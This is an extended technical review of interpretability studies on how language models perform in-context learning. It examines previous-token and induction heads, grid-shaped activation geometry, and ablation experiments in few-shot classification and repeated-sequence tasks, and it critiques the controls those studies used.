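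Arditi could have checked numbers from the neighbour-mixing formula instead of judging the grid by eye. In an original calculation for this grid, full-strength mixing puts 37% of the variance of the class means in the first two components, compared with 13% for random vectors without mixing. It also lowers the ratio of Dirichlet energy to total variance from 6.4 to 3.6. Weaker mixing gives values in between. Comparing measured values with these would help show whether suppression removed all of the grid or only enough to make it unrecognizable in the plot.

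The experiment also used one set of 16 words. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same task, but each of its 200 trials draws words from a pool of common nouns, assigns them to the grid anew, and averages over walks from every starting word. Repeating the suppression experiment this way would show whether its result depends on a particular arrangement of words.

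### What Arditi predicted and what came afterwards

The induction hypothesis predicted that removing either kind of head would lower the score more than removing random heads, and the experiment confirmed this. Arditi states no comparable prediction about the geometry, because neighbour mixing was proposed only after the suppression result.

Neighbour mixing then led to the new prediction that single activations should lie between the average activations for the current and preceding words. Arditi's plot of single positions confirmed this, showing separate clusters for "math" after "plane" and "math" after "egg".

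This result is more informative than another plot of the grid would have been. If the model only moved each word to its place on the grid, all occurrences of "math" should lie around the same point, whichever word came before. But language models routinely carry some information about the preceding word, so the prediction was fairly likely to hold anyway. Arditi did not repeat the plot with the previous-token heads suppressed, which would have shown whether those heads supply that information.

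In the same plot, mixing at full strength would put "math" after "plane" in the same place as "plane" after "math", because both activations would contain the two words in equal parts. At lower strength, the two clusters would move apart. The distance between them, relative to the distance between the two class means, therefore gives an estimate of the mixing weight. A researcher could use this estimate to predict the share of variance in the first two components and then check the prediction.

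The suppression results also fit the view that Arditi set out to replace, in which the model first builds the grid and then reads its predictions from it. Arditi found that removing induction heads lowered the score but left the grid intact, while removing previous-token heads destroyed both. We would expect the same results if previous-token heads built the grid and induction heads read the predictions from it.

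Removing induction heads changes the score but leaves the grid intact. No suppression in the experiment destroys the grid while leaving the score unchanged, so the results fall short of a double dissociation. The by-product view implies that this second result should be possible. Suppressing previous-token heads can't produce this result, because their output both creates the grid and supplies the tags that induction heads need.

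### Three explanations of the same shape

Park and colleagues proposed that the model implicitly searches for an arrangement with low Dirichlet energy. They proved that if the class means minimise this energy without collapsing, their leading principal components are the smoothest non-constant patterns on the graph. These patterns form the graph's spectral embedding, which is often used to draw graphs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first two components matched this embedding with cosine similarities of about 0.95 on the grid, 0.94 and 0.93 on the ring, and about 0.75 on the hexagonal network.

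Neighbour mixing produces nearly the same arrangement without a search. For the four-by-four grid, the leading patterns of one full-strength mixing step have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the spectral embedding, calculated for this report after the plot is rotated to match. The similarity of 0.95 in the model therefore does not favour energy minimisation over mixing.

Mixing also reproduces a flaw in the model's grid, which is narrower near the edges than in the middle. The mixing formula makes the outer rows about 80% as wide as the middle ones because words at the edge have fewer neighbours. Park and colleagues attributed the narrowing to the walk visiting outer words less often, but the number of visits cancels out of the formula.

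The original group's closest thing to a reply is a 2025 theory by Yang, Tanaka and Hu, which came before the criticism. Yang and Tanaka had worked on the original experiment. In their theory, attention repeatedly averages each word with its graph neighbours, and smooth patterns outlast rough ones. They reject falling energy as the root cause because it leaves open why the model would minimise energy, and because the energy never reaches zero, although putting all the words at one point would achieve that. When they measured Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, with the overall size of the activations held constant, total energy fell while the energy of the smoothest patterns rose, as would happen if attention averaged words with their neighbours.

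They also attribute the narrow edges to the graph rather than to noise. In their model, attention weights words in proportion to how often they occur, so the network effectively uses a reweighted version of the grid. Their predicted shape closely matches the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B at positions 2,360 to 2,560. But one mixing step already narrows the edges, so this match does not show that the reweighting is necessary.

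The theory is more useful for explaining why the grid appears late, which Arditi could not do. According to Yang, Tanaka and Hu, an activation at position $k$ differs from its long-run value by at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{k}} ,$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the layer and grows slowly with the length of the text. Halving this bound takes roughly four times as much text. Activations should therefore settle gradually, which fits a late grid better than a single previous-token head does. The theory takes the attention patterns as given, however, so it does not explain how the model comes to attend to graph neighbours in the first place.

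Yang, Tanaka and Hu describe attention to neighbours as a generalised form of induction. Arditi's results count somewhat against this theory, because the grid was still visible in the plots after the 32 strongest induction heads were removed. However, the remaining score of 0.40 suggests that weaker induction heads kept working, and a plot can hide a partial loss, so the results don't refute the theory. Measuring the energy ratio while removing increasing numbers of induction heads would be a fairer test. The ratio should rise steadily if the theory is right.

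Predicting how the model handles errors in the walk is less useful for choosing between the accounts. Yang, Tanaka and Hu made 1% of the steps jump to a random word. With enough text, the model's predicted steps all followed the grid again. They attribute this to the model's bias towards smooth patterns, but a circuit that copied the most common successor would also ignore the jumps, because random jumps rarely make a wrong word the most common successor.

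### Removing the directions that hold the grid

If the model uses the grid, changing an activation's place on it should change the prediction. Park and colleagues tested this on the last word of a walk. They adjusted the first two or three principal components of its activation to match the average for a different word, the target, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target. They repeated this for 1,000 texts and every possible target.

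On the grid, the top prediction was a neighbour of the target in 57% of cases with two components and 68% with three, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random vector. The directions that show the grid therefore influence the prediction. But the average for a word also contains the word's own vector, so the change partly makes the model process the current word as a different one. An induction head would then look up that word's successors without a map. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and the causal link incomplete.

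In the replication, jackransome removed the directions instead. The grid's plane varies slightly between texts, so they took the first two principal components from each of ten walks, all with the same words in the same places, and ran PCA on those 20 directions. Three new directions captured 93.3% of the variation. In tests on ten prompts of 1,500 tokens each, removing these three lowered the valid-step probability from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

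The random control is too weak. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost no information that distinguishes one word from another, whereas the three grid directions are among those in which the word averages differ most. Removing the grid directions therefore removes part of each word's own vector and part of the tag for the preceding word. The induction circuit needs both, so the score could fall even if no part of the model uses the grid. A stricter control would remove the plane that holds the grid when the same words are arranged differently. jackransome found that this plane is barely aligned with the original one, but it should still lie in directions that distinguish these words.

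A second experiment combined this removal with head suppression. Suppressing the top 32 "copy heads" alone gave a score of 28%. These seem to be previous-token heads, since the post credits them with neighbour mixing and the score is close to Arditi's 0.30. Removing the three directions as well gave 20%, which is at chance. The post puts chance at 18.8%, because a word has three neighbours out of 16 on average, but a walk visits well-connected words more often, and weighting words by their visits gives 19.8%.

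The post concludes that the grid is a significant part of how copy heads contribute to the task, but the last eight-point drop suggests a different reading. According to Arditi's plots, little of the grid should remain once the top 32 previous-token heads are gone. If removing three more directions still lowers performance by eight points, those directions probably hold something else the task needs, such as the identity of the current word. Weak mixing by the remaining heads could also explain the drop, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

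The summary by jackransome also gets Arditi's main geometric result wrong. It says that removing induction heads destroyed both performance and geometry, but Arditi reports that the grid remained after this removal and broke up only when previous-token heads were removed. The mistake may come from using "induction heads" to mean the whole circuit, an ambiguity that Arditi points out.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the tags and the grid as the same thing. A tag is present in the activation at a single position, and the induction circuit uses it. The grid appears only when a researcher averages many activations for each word, which the model doesn't need to do. The model can therefore use the tags even if the grid is only a by-product.

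One could separate the two views by subtracting the average contribution of a word's neighbours from every activation for that word. The class means would then lose the grid, but activations for the same word would still differ depending on the preceding word. If the neighbour-mixing account is right and nothing else in the model uses the grid, the score should fall far less than it does when one removes the previous-token heads. Some loss would still be compatible with the by-product view, because the subtraction also removes some of the information about the preceding word.

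### Activations borrowed from another text

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that the model represents the graph as a whole as well as copying. Part of their evidence comes from two texts that end in the same word, one from a grid and one from a ring. They ran the model on the ring text, but replaced the activation at its last position with the one from the grid text. When they did this in late layers, the model switched almost completely to predicting the word's neighbours in the grid.

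To rule out simple copying, they separately checked the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring text. The swap raised these words' scores too, but only from about layer 26 onward. They take this as evidence that the model does more than repeat transitions from the text.

The control does not rule out copying in the text that supplied the activation. The model had read a walk over the grid there, so its induction heads could already have copied the grid neighbours into the last position. Moving this activation into the ring text would then move the copied words too. The effect appears in late layers, which fits this explanation because the prediction should be largely complete by then. A stronger test would leave some grid edges out of both texts.

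The same team also found that the model needed less text to learn the ring than the grid. They attribute this to a bias toward simpler graphs, meaning those with fewer edges, and expect induction heads to learn both at the same rate. But the grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16, so each edge of the ring occurs 1.5 times as often in a text of the same length. If copying becomes more reliable when a pair of words recurs, a circuit without a bias toward simpler graphs could also learn the ring first. Comparing two graphs with the same number of edges but different shapes would better distinguish these explanations.

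Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that steering activations towards the grid worked much less well for edges that had not appeared in the text. They took this as a sign that local transitions still matter, and they do not claim that their results exclude induction circuits. They propose suppressing individual heads as a next step, which would connect their results to Arditi's.

### Whether the model can use the grid elsewhere

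Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can apply such a structure to another task. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and inert if a researcher can decode it but the model does not use it. The same representation can therefore be deployable for continuing the walk and inert in a different task.

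The test used three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model, on grids and lines of words. In one condition, the walk began the model's own answer, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to name the next word in its reply. Across 1,000 assignments of words, the models did well in the first condition but struggled in the second. The geometry was about equally good in both, and extending the text to about 1,500 tokens did not help.

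An induction circuit should have this difficulty because it forms its query from the current token. In the first condition, that token is a word on the grid. In the second, formatting tokens come between the last word and the reply, so the query no longer matches the right earlier positions. If the model had a map it could use at any position, a few extra tokens should matter much less.

The equal geometry is less surprising given that a transformer processes text from left to right, so nothing after the walk can change the activations during the walk. Only the text before the walk could have made the geometry differ between the two conditions.

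A second task required more than copying. After a walk, the model was given examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two steps below it on the grid, and had to apply the rule to a new word. The four open models did poorly on most versions of this task. On the four-by-four grid, they reached about 40% accuracy for both the one-step and the two-step rule.

Even that result may require little knowledge of the grid. For the one-step rule, Lepori and colleagues calculate that choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would give 33% accuracy. The two-step rule has only eight valid pairs on this grid, and the prompt showed six of them, which contain 12 different words. Excluding those words and the word in question leaves three candidates, so a model that only avoided words from the examples would also be right 33% of the time.

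Some models scored above 75% on the same rules when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word explicitly, so the examples were not the main obstacle. The team also found that activations for the same words reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. They take this as a sign that the models were not applying what they had learned from the walk.

Neighbour mixing offers a simpler explanation for the last result. Every word in the walk follows one of its neighbours, but words in the examples follow formatting or a word chosen by the rule. In the examples, previous-token heads therefore add something other than a neighbour, so the grid should fade. The finding fits the mechanism Arditi proposed, though Lepori and colleagues did not design the experiment to test it and suppressed no heads.

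They also tested four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These models did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Because their activations are not public, the test could measure how well the models use the structure but not the geometry of their activations.

These experiments leave little reason to think that the open models use the grid as a general-purpose map. They are less conclusive about the original task, where the directions that hold the grid do affect the prediction. The simplest explanation is that these directions also contain parts of the word vectors and tags that copying depends on, but no experiment described here removed the grid while leaving the word vectors and tags intact.

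### Why a by-product is still evidence

The geometry can be used to test a circuit hypothesis even if it isn't useful to the model. It only has to depend on the circuit in a way that rival explanations would not predict.

In Arditi's experiment, the grid depended on previous-token heads but did not visibly depend on the strongest induction heads. This supports the claim that previous-token heads write information about one word into the position of the next, but it provides little evidence about the induction heads, the other half of the circuit. Removing the top 32 induction heads cut the score by more than half, yet the plot still showed a grid, so the plot alone would not reveal most of the damage. Testing the induction half would require looking for the copied successor at the current position.

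## Test on few-shot classification

In few-shot classification, a model reads several labelled examples and then labels a new text. If the induction circuit handles this task, it should copy a label word to the last position of the prompt. Yang and colleagues, who defined the separability and alignment measures described earlier, suppressed previous-token heads and induction heads in this task and measured activation geometry at every layer.

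### The task and the two expected effects

A short few-shot classification prompt is "I don't like it. Answer: negative. I like it. Answer:", which the model should continue with "positive". In the main experiments, the prompt contained eight labelled examples followed by the text to classify, called the query. Three of the six datasets involve classifying a single text, such as a film review or a question, and the other three involve judging whether one statement follows from another. The team measured the activation at the final colon.

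Under the proposed circuit, induction heads should improve alignment. Every earlier colon was followed by a label word, so previous-token heads can tag each label as "preceded by a colon". Induction heads at the final colon can then find the labels and copy them, which should turn the activation towards the label words' readout vectors.

Previous-token heads might also improve separability. They pass content from each position to the next, so they may help carry the meaning of the query to the colon. Activations at the colon would then lie further apart for queries with different labels.

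Neither expectation follows from the circuit alone. Matching on the colon finds all eight labels equally well, so a head must also compare the query with the examples to choose the right one, as in fuzzy induction. The token before the final colon is "Answer" or "Sentiment" in every query, so a previous-token head there copies useful content only if other heads have already brought it to that token. Previous-token heads alone can move information by at most one position per layer.

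### How separability and alignment limit accuracy

Yang and colleagues give a short proof that separability limits accuracy. With only two possible answers, A and B, the model chooses A when the activation $x$ satisfies $(r_A - r_B)^\top x \ge 0$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the readout vectors. This rule defines a flat boundary, so it can't classify more queries correctly than the best flat boundary does. Other words in the vocabulary can only reduce accuracy, by outranking both labels.

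Accuracy reaches the bound if no other word outranks the labels and the best separating direction is parallel to $r_A - r_B$. For more than two labels, the team derives a similar bound from every pair of labels.

The theorem nearly restates what a linear readout does, but it gives a useful list of ways classification can fail: the classes may overlap, they may differ along a direction the readout does not use, or the model may prefer a word that isn't a label. Overlapping classes alone should not push accuracy far below that of picking labels at random, which would average about 39% on these six datasets.

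### Separability rises before alignment

In Llama-2-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, separability rises quickly in the early layers and then levels off, while alignment stays low at first and rises sharply later. The effective dimension, measured with the participation ratio, first increases and then falls as alignment improves. Yang and colleagues found this two-stage pattern in all seven models they tested, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) reports the two stages in the same order on three datasets, using a somewhat different measure of alignment.

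Without examples, Llama-2-70B answers only 0.24% of the queries correctly, but its activations are almost as separable as with eight examples. Increasing the number of examples from four to 24 also hardly changes separability but steadily improves alignment. The model can evidently distinguish the classes without examples and mainly lacks the information that it should answer with a particular label word.

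The pattern suggests where each kind of head might act, since previous-token heads are concentrated in early layers and induction heads appear later. But many other components differ between early and late layers, so layer position alone cannot identify the cause.

Replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols shows that some alignment does not come from copying. In one dataset, the examples used "@", "#" and "!" instead of "true", "maybe" and "false", but the word "False" still appeared among the main directions of the activations at layer 24. The symbols did not appear until layer 45, and they competed with the original labels up to the last layers.

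Symbol labels would make a cleaner test of copying, because the model can learn that "@" stands for "true" only from the prompt. Yang and colleagues did not suppress heads in this setting.

### Zeroing a tenth of the heads

The team ranked heads using 50 queries from each dataset. They scored previous-token heads much as other studies do, but their induction score is the total attention from the final colon to the label words, rather than attention on repeated random tokens. They zeroed the output of the top 10% of heads on either list, roughly 500 heads in Llama-2-70B. As a control, they zeroed as many random heads from outside both groups.

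Removing previous-token heads from Llama-2-70B substantially reduced separability. It also lowered mean-based alignment, which compares the distance between the classes along the readout direction with their spread, but it hardly affected the other alignment measures. Removing induction heads severely reduced every alignment measure but left separability largely intact. The table gives accuracy for all seven models, averaged over the six datasets.

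| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 75.13% | 10.59% | 0.70% | 48.15% |
| Llama-2-13B | 74.79% | 23.19% | 1.16% | 73.49% |
| Llama-2-70B | 80.57% | 33.11% | 2.50% | 79.13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.20% | 31.49% | 0.00% | 47.86% |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.09% | 26.89% | 0.92% | 77.89% |
| Gemma-2B | 66.16% | 16.24% | 1.20% | 36.48% |
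| Gemma-7B | 79.06% | 25.60% | 5.66% | 40.82% |

Removing random heads had a negligible effect on accuracy in only three of these models, although Yang and colleagues describe the effect as negligible. In the other four, it lowered accuracy by 27 to 38 percentage points, and the two Gemma models fell to about chance. Zeroing a tenth of the heads evidently does a lot of general damage in those four models. Yang and colleagues also did not match the random heads to the previous-token heads by layer, so part of the difference between the two may come from damage to early layers.

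The team also did not commit to a prediction for either kind of head before the measurement. In their theoretical section, they state only that suppressing a head can lower accuracy if the final activations lose separability or alignment. They present the division of labour between previous-token heads and induction heads as a finding of the ablation. They could have predicted it from the two-stage pattern, but the published order of the argument gives no sign that they did.

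### Naming a label and choosing the right one

The fall in alignment is less informative than it looks. At the last layer, output alignment is by definition the model's accuracy, so reporting that both fell gives the same result twice. The choice of heads also makes a fall likely, because removing the heads that attend most to the label words should leave less information about those words at the final colon.

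An accuracy of 2.50% is also far below the 39% or so that a model would get by guessing among the label words, so Llama-2-70B must have almost stopped naming labels. The accuracy is therefore little evidence of whether induction heads help the model choose the right label.

The other alignment measures can help with this question. Suppose that a head writes $v_A$ when it attends to label A and $v_B$ when it attends to label B, and that it always pays the same total attention to labels. With $\delta$ as the readout direction that separates the labels, the head increases the distance between the class means along $\delta$ by

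$$\left(\bar\alpha_{A|A} - \bar\alpha_{A|B}\right)\,\delta^\top (v_A - v_B),$$

where $\bar\alpha_{A|A}$ is the average attention to A labels when the correct answer is A, and $\bar\alpha_{A|B}$ is the average when it is B. If the head ignores the content of the query, the two averages are equal and the distance doesn't change. Such a head can still raise the logits of both labels, so it helps the model name a label without helping it choose.

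The fall in mean-based alignment therefore suggests that the removed heads did more than copy labels indiscriminately. Variance-based alignment is weaker evidence, because indiscriminate copying can increase the variance along $\delta$ if some prompts contain more A labels than others.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues mainly concerns naming. They averaged each induction head's output over 50 prompts, summed the averages, and added the resulting vector at layer 30 when the model had no examples, which raised accuracy substantially. Adding the same vector to every input does not change separability or most alignment measures at that layer, so any immediate benefit must come from making label words more likely in general. Later layers may still respond to the vector by using class information that was already present.

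*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates the two functions more directly by distinguishing task-recognition heads, which move activations into a subspace associated with the task's labels, from task-learning heads, which turn them towards the correct label. Suppressing the top three task-recognition heads in each layer stopped activations from moving into the subspace. Suppressing the top three task-learning heads in each layer removed the difference between the labels' logits. Suppressing three random heads in each layer, a control matched by layer, had little effect. The paper first found these relations by correlation and then checked them by suppression, so the result was at least expected.

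### Examples without the correct label

If none of the examples in a prompt has the query's label, a head that only copies labels can promote only wrong answers, so removing it should leave accuracy unchanged or improve it. Yang and colleagues tested this with the names of 90 famous people, each with one of six professions. Every prompt contained four examples, none with the query's profession.

In Llama-2-70B, accuracy instead fell from 57.78% to 37.78% without induction heads. In four of the smaller models, it fell below 7%. The heads that attend to labels must therefore do more than copy them literally. For example, a label such as "singer" may also make other professions more likely. The team attributes the result to the same mechanism, but the result is a problem for any account that relies only on literal copying.

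The results from prompts without examples are easier to reconcile with copying. On these prompts, suppressing induction heads had almost no effect on separability or alignment. Suppressing previous-token heads lowered both, so the measures still had room to fall. The heads that attend to labels therefore affect the geometry only when the prompt contains labels, which would be unexpected if suppressing them simply damaged the model.

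### The separability result and the wiring

The effect of previous-token heads on separability is more informative, because the way the team selected these heads does not imply it. The accompanying fall in mean-based alignment is part of the same effect, since moving the classes closer together usually also shrinks the distance between their means along the readout direction.

But separability also fell in prompts without examples, where the induction circuit had nothing to copy. Previous-token heads probably help the model process text in general, for instance by combining the pieces of a word or linking "not" to the word after it. Disrupting this would make the queries harder to tell apart, whether or not induction heads used the result. Without previous-token heads, accuracy also fell below 39% in all seven models. In most of them, the drop was too large for overlapping classes alone to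 plausibly explain, so these models probably also output labels less often.

A stricter test of the circuit is whether suppressing previous-token heads disrupts induction heads. Without tags from previous-token heads, induction heads should find fewer of the labels, and alignment should fall in later layers. In Llama-2-70B, however, suppressing previous-token heads hardly changed most alignment measures. Either the remaining 90% of heads supplied enough tags, as other heads seem to do in GPT-2 small, or the heads that read the labels found them in another way.

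Measuring how strongly the induction heads attend to the labels after this suppression would help distinguish these explanations. If their attention doesn't change, they don't depend on the removed previous-token heads. As it stands, the experiment supports two different roles for the heads but provides little evidence that they form a circuit.

### Removing information instead of copying labels

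Heads can also improve alignment without copying a label. Suppose 2% of the variance lies along the readout direction. Adding variance along this direction can raise the share to 10%, but so can removing variance along other directions, if the amount removed is about four fifths of the total.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* that few-shot examples work in large part by leading the model to discard information the current task does not need. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", the model might answer "President" or "Male", because its activation contains information relevant to many tasks.

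They first trained a filter that compresses the activation at the last position into a few directions. With Llama-3.2-1B and no examples, a filter limited to two directions greatly improved accuracy on film reviews. But the filter also has a part that converts the compressed information into an output. Retraining only this part made the model answer "A" or "B" instead of "positive" or "negative", with 84% accuracy. Retraining only the compressing part gave 0%. The filter turns activations towards the readout as well as removing information, so its success does not show that removal alone is enough.

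Cho and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in ordinary activations passes through a trained filter. In the middle and late layers, this share grew as they added examples, and its growth closely followed accuracy. An instruction without examples also improved accuracy, but barely changed the geometry.

To find the responsible heads, they suppressed heads one at a time and selected those whose suppression reduced the share that passes through the filter, which they call denoising heads. Few of these heads also attended strongly to the label words. The head they examined most closely attended mainly to the query, which does not fit the idea that it copies a label from an example.

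Suppressing all the selected denoising heads had a moderate effect when the examples included the correct label. In Llama-3-8B, it lowered accuracy from 80.47% to 75.11%, while suppressing random heads from the same layers gave 79.70%. When the correct label was absent, its accuracy fell from 21.66% to 7.52%, compared with 18.94% for random heads. The paper describes accuracy in this condition as collapsing to nearly zero, but the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B still reached 37.51%. The search covered only some of the layers in these two models, so it may have missed many denoising heads.

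These results help explain how a model can give an answer it has not seen as a label. They also suggest that the alignment measured by Yang and colleagues has more than one source. Yang and colleagues found that keeping only the ten directions with the most variance could raise the accuracy of a direct readout by more than ten percentage points in some layers. Reporting the variance along the readout direction separately from the total variance would show whether suppressing induction heads removes a copied label or leaves more irrelevant information behind.

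Cho and colleagues also point out a limit to the account. Classification maps many inputs to a few labels, so a model can discard most of the differences between inputs. Naming a country's capital requires keeping each country distinct, and no filter they trained improved on the unfiltered model in this task.

### Function vector heads as a rival explanation

The heads that Yang and colleagues call induction heads may include many function vector heads, which encode the task that the examples illustrate. To identify function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt first shuffled the labels in the examples, which makes the task unclear. They then replaced one head's output with its average on correctly labelled prompts and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

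In seven of their 12 models, the top 2% of heads by this measure did not overlap with the top 2% by induction score. But in most models, the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top 10% by induction score would therefore also remove many function vector heads.

Yang and colleagues used a different induction score, so this overlap doesn't directly apply to their heads. Their score may select even more function vector heads, because it is higher for heads that attend to label words in the examples and doesn't test whether a head continues a repeated string. The very large drop they observed is therefore compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy when function vector heads are left intact. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* also compared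 the two groups after excluding the strongest heads of the other type from each. In all three of its models, removing function vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did.

If a function vector head writes the same vector for every query in a task, removing it should make label words less likely but leave mean-based alignment unchanged immediately after that layer. If an induction head selects labels according to the query, removing it should reduce both the probability of label words and the alignment. Yang and colleagues found that alignment fell, which is evidence that heads select labels at least partly according to the query. But they removed many heads across many layers at once, so alignment may have fallen because later layers lacked a task vector they normally use to separate the classes.

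Mean ablation could distinguish these possibilities. Replacing each head's output with its average over prompts from the same task keeps the task vector but stops the head from responding to the individual query. Accuracy should stay high if the heads mainly provide a task vector, but fall towards 39%, not zero, if they mainly choose the label. The zero ablation used by Yang and colleagues removes both contributions, so it cannot show which one mattered.

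### Disrupting the geometry first

*Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reverses the test by changing the geometry and then examining the heads. The study gave Ministral 3 (3B), a model that accepts images and text, nine labelled images from three classes and then a tenth to classify. The labels were the made-up words "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip", so the model could not guess the answer from their meaning. Its accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

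Class information was hard to detect in the activations at the colon before each label. Assigning the query to the class whose examples had the most similar average activation there gave an accuracy close to guessing. The team then trained a linear projection on more than 32,000 classification tasks from ten datasets to bring activations for the same class together. At layer 16, the projected activations gave an accuracy of about 90%, higher than the model's own. The projection mainly used about ten directions, and the same subspace worked for all ten datasets. It also helped separate positive from negative film reviews, although the training used only images.

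The researchers removed the 15 most important directions from the activations at every position after layer 16. The model's accuracy fell by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points when they removed a random 128-dimensional subspace. Removing the 15 directions only at the colons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. De Senneville and colleagues suggest that later layers copied the missing information back from other text tokens.

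They also measured how well each attention head could find examples of the correct class. For each head, they assigned the query to the class whose examples received the most attention from the final colon. The share of heads in the later layers that were right more than 80% of the time fell from 14.77% before the intervention to 1.42% afterwards (from 52 to 5 of 352 heads). Among induction heads, it fell from 23.29% to 1.37% (probably from 17 to 1 of 73).

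This result is evidence about how induction heads find the right example, a question the experiment by Yang and colleagues left open. The heads' attention seems to depend on a geometry in which similar images lie close together. But the team had trained the projection to find the directions that distinguish the classes, so removing those directions should disrupt almost any comparison based on class. They don't report a random-subspace control for the accuracy of individual heads.

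The 80% threshold probably exaggerates the effect too. A head that falls from 82% to 78% counts as lost, although it still classifies correctly most of the time. The model remained at about 70% accuracy after losing the 15 directions, so either many weaker heads were still useful together or the model had another way to classify the images.

Results on other tasks provide some evidence that removing the subspace does not damage the model generally. With two examples per class, removing it lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on a different image-classification task. But accuracy rose by 6.5 points when the model had to decide whether two images matched. The team suggests that similarity to earlier examples is misleading in the matching task, because the answer depends only on the two images in the query. They ran each of these tests on only 200 tasks, and one of the four matching tasks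 did not improve.

The study also supports the order that Yang and colleagues observed. Randomly assigning the labels barely affected how the subspace formed up to layer 16, but it made the classes less separable afterwards. The number of induction heads rose suddenly just after that layer. The model therefore seems to organise the images by content first and use their labels later.

Previous-token heads do not seem to bring this content to the colon. In layer 16, three heads attended from the colon to the query image, often to the same few positions regardless of what the image showed. These heads resemble the denoising head that Cho and colleagues examined, which attended to the query's text. A better test of separability in text would therefore select heads by how strongly they attend from the final colon to the query, and compare the effect of suppressing them with that of suppressing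 previous-token heads.

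## Test on repeated sequences

A block of random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself is a much simpler setting than few-shot classification, where an induction head has to pick the right label out of several and other heads may contribute. Researchers compute the induction score on such sequences. The two copies can also be compared, because they contain the same tokens but the induction circuit can predict the next token only in the second.

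### The predicted difference between the copies

Let the block be $s_1, \dots, s_N$, with all tokens different and in random order. At position $t$ in the first copy, the model has no way of knowing $s_{t+1}$. At position $N+t$ in the second copy, an induction head should attend to position $t+1$ and copy $s_{t+1}$ into the residual stream. From that layer on, the activation should point more towards the readout vector of $s_{t+1}$ than towards those of other tokens in the block. One can score this at layer $\ell$ as

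$$g_i^\ell = x_i^\ell \cdot \left(r_{s_{t+1}} - \frac{1}{N-t-1}\sum_{k=t+2}^{N} r_{s_k}\right), \qquad i = t \ \text{ or } \ i = N+t ,$$

where $r_s$ is the readout vector of token $s$ and $x_i^\ell$ is the activation after the model's usual rescaling. The geometric signature is the average difference between the copies, $g_{N+t}^\ell - g_t^\ell$. It should be close to zero before the first induction head and positive from that layer on.

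The comparison tokens all come later in the block than $s_{t+1}$. In the first copy, none of them has appeared yet, so the score averages zero for any model. In the second copy, all of them have appeared, so a general tendency to repeat earlier tokens cancels out. A head that only attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token can't raise the score either, because the activation at that position contains no information about what comes next.

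Tags give a second measure, since previous-token heads should write information about the preceding token in both copies.

| Heads suppressed | Tags in both copies | Next-token score, first copy | Next-token score, second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Present | Zero | Positive |
| Induction heads | Present | Zero | Near zero |
| Previous-token heads | Mostly gone | Zero | Near zero |
| Matched other heads | Present | Zero | Positive |

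The zeros for the first copy follow from the random order of the tokens, so they are a baseline rather than a risky prediction. A riskier prediction is that suppressing induction heads will barely change the distances between first-copy activations. These heads have nothing to match in the first copy, so they should attend to the first token and write nearly the same vector at every position. This prediction does not apply to previous-token heads, because suppressing them removes tags from the first copy too.

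GPT-2 small's behaviour is consistent with this. When *The Communication Map of a Transformer* froze thirty heads at their averages, nearly all the model's copying ability disappeared, but its loss on the first copy of each sequence barely changed.

### Induction heads at rest and when triggered

Adler and colleagues used their attention averages to measure when a head does something unusual. For a given text, they predict the head's output from how much it normally attends to each kind of token present and what it normally copies from that token. The prediction $\hat z$ ignores word order. They then compare its direction with that of the actual output $z$:

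$$\text{deviation} = 1 - \cos(z, \hat z).$$

In this test, GPT-2 small processed 500 passages of 128 tokens from web pages, each shown twice. At the start of the second copy, the loss fell sharply and the average deviation across all heads rose. The more the deviation rose for a token, the more its loss fell.

Adler and colleagues also compared each head's deviation on ordinary text with its deviation on second copies. The four largest increases, between 0.48 and 0.64, were all in induction heads. On ordinary text, the induction heads' deviations were among the lowest third in the network. This fits a circuit that is mostly inactive until a pattern recurs.

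Some other heads also responded to the repetition. The value for one head that mainly moves positional information fell from 0.395 to 0.166. A difference between the two kinds of text is therefore not enough to identify an induction head.

A test with random tokens more closely matches the prediction for the two copies. Each prompt had 12 random tokens followed by a partial repeat. The team measured the deviation at the last token of the repeat and, as a control, at a token in the first copy. In GPT-2 small, the average deviation over all heads was 0.46 in the repeat and 0.29 in the control. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.54 and 0.41.

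They also split the deviation into parts due to unusual attention and unusual content at the attended positions. Literal induction should mainly affect attention, because the head attends to an unusual position but copies an ordinary token. Attention accounts for 0.15 of the 0.17 difference between repeat and control in GPT-2 small, but only 0.06 of 0.13 in Gemma-2-2B. Simple copying therefore describes the GPT-2 result better than the Gemma result, although both figures average over every head in each model.

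Previous-token heads had very low deviations when the researchers averaged each head's output over many texts before comparing it with the prediction. Adler and colleagues suggest that lookup circuits generally work in two stages, with one set of heads writing the same kind of tag at every position and another using the tags only when the context requires it. The proposed induction circuit fits this description, but a low deviation is weak evidence that a head writes tags. It means only that the head's average output is predictable from the tokens involved, and heads with other functions also had low deviations.

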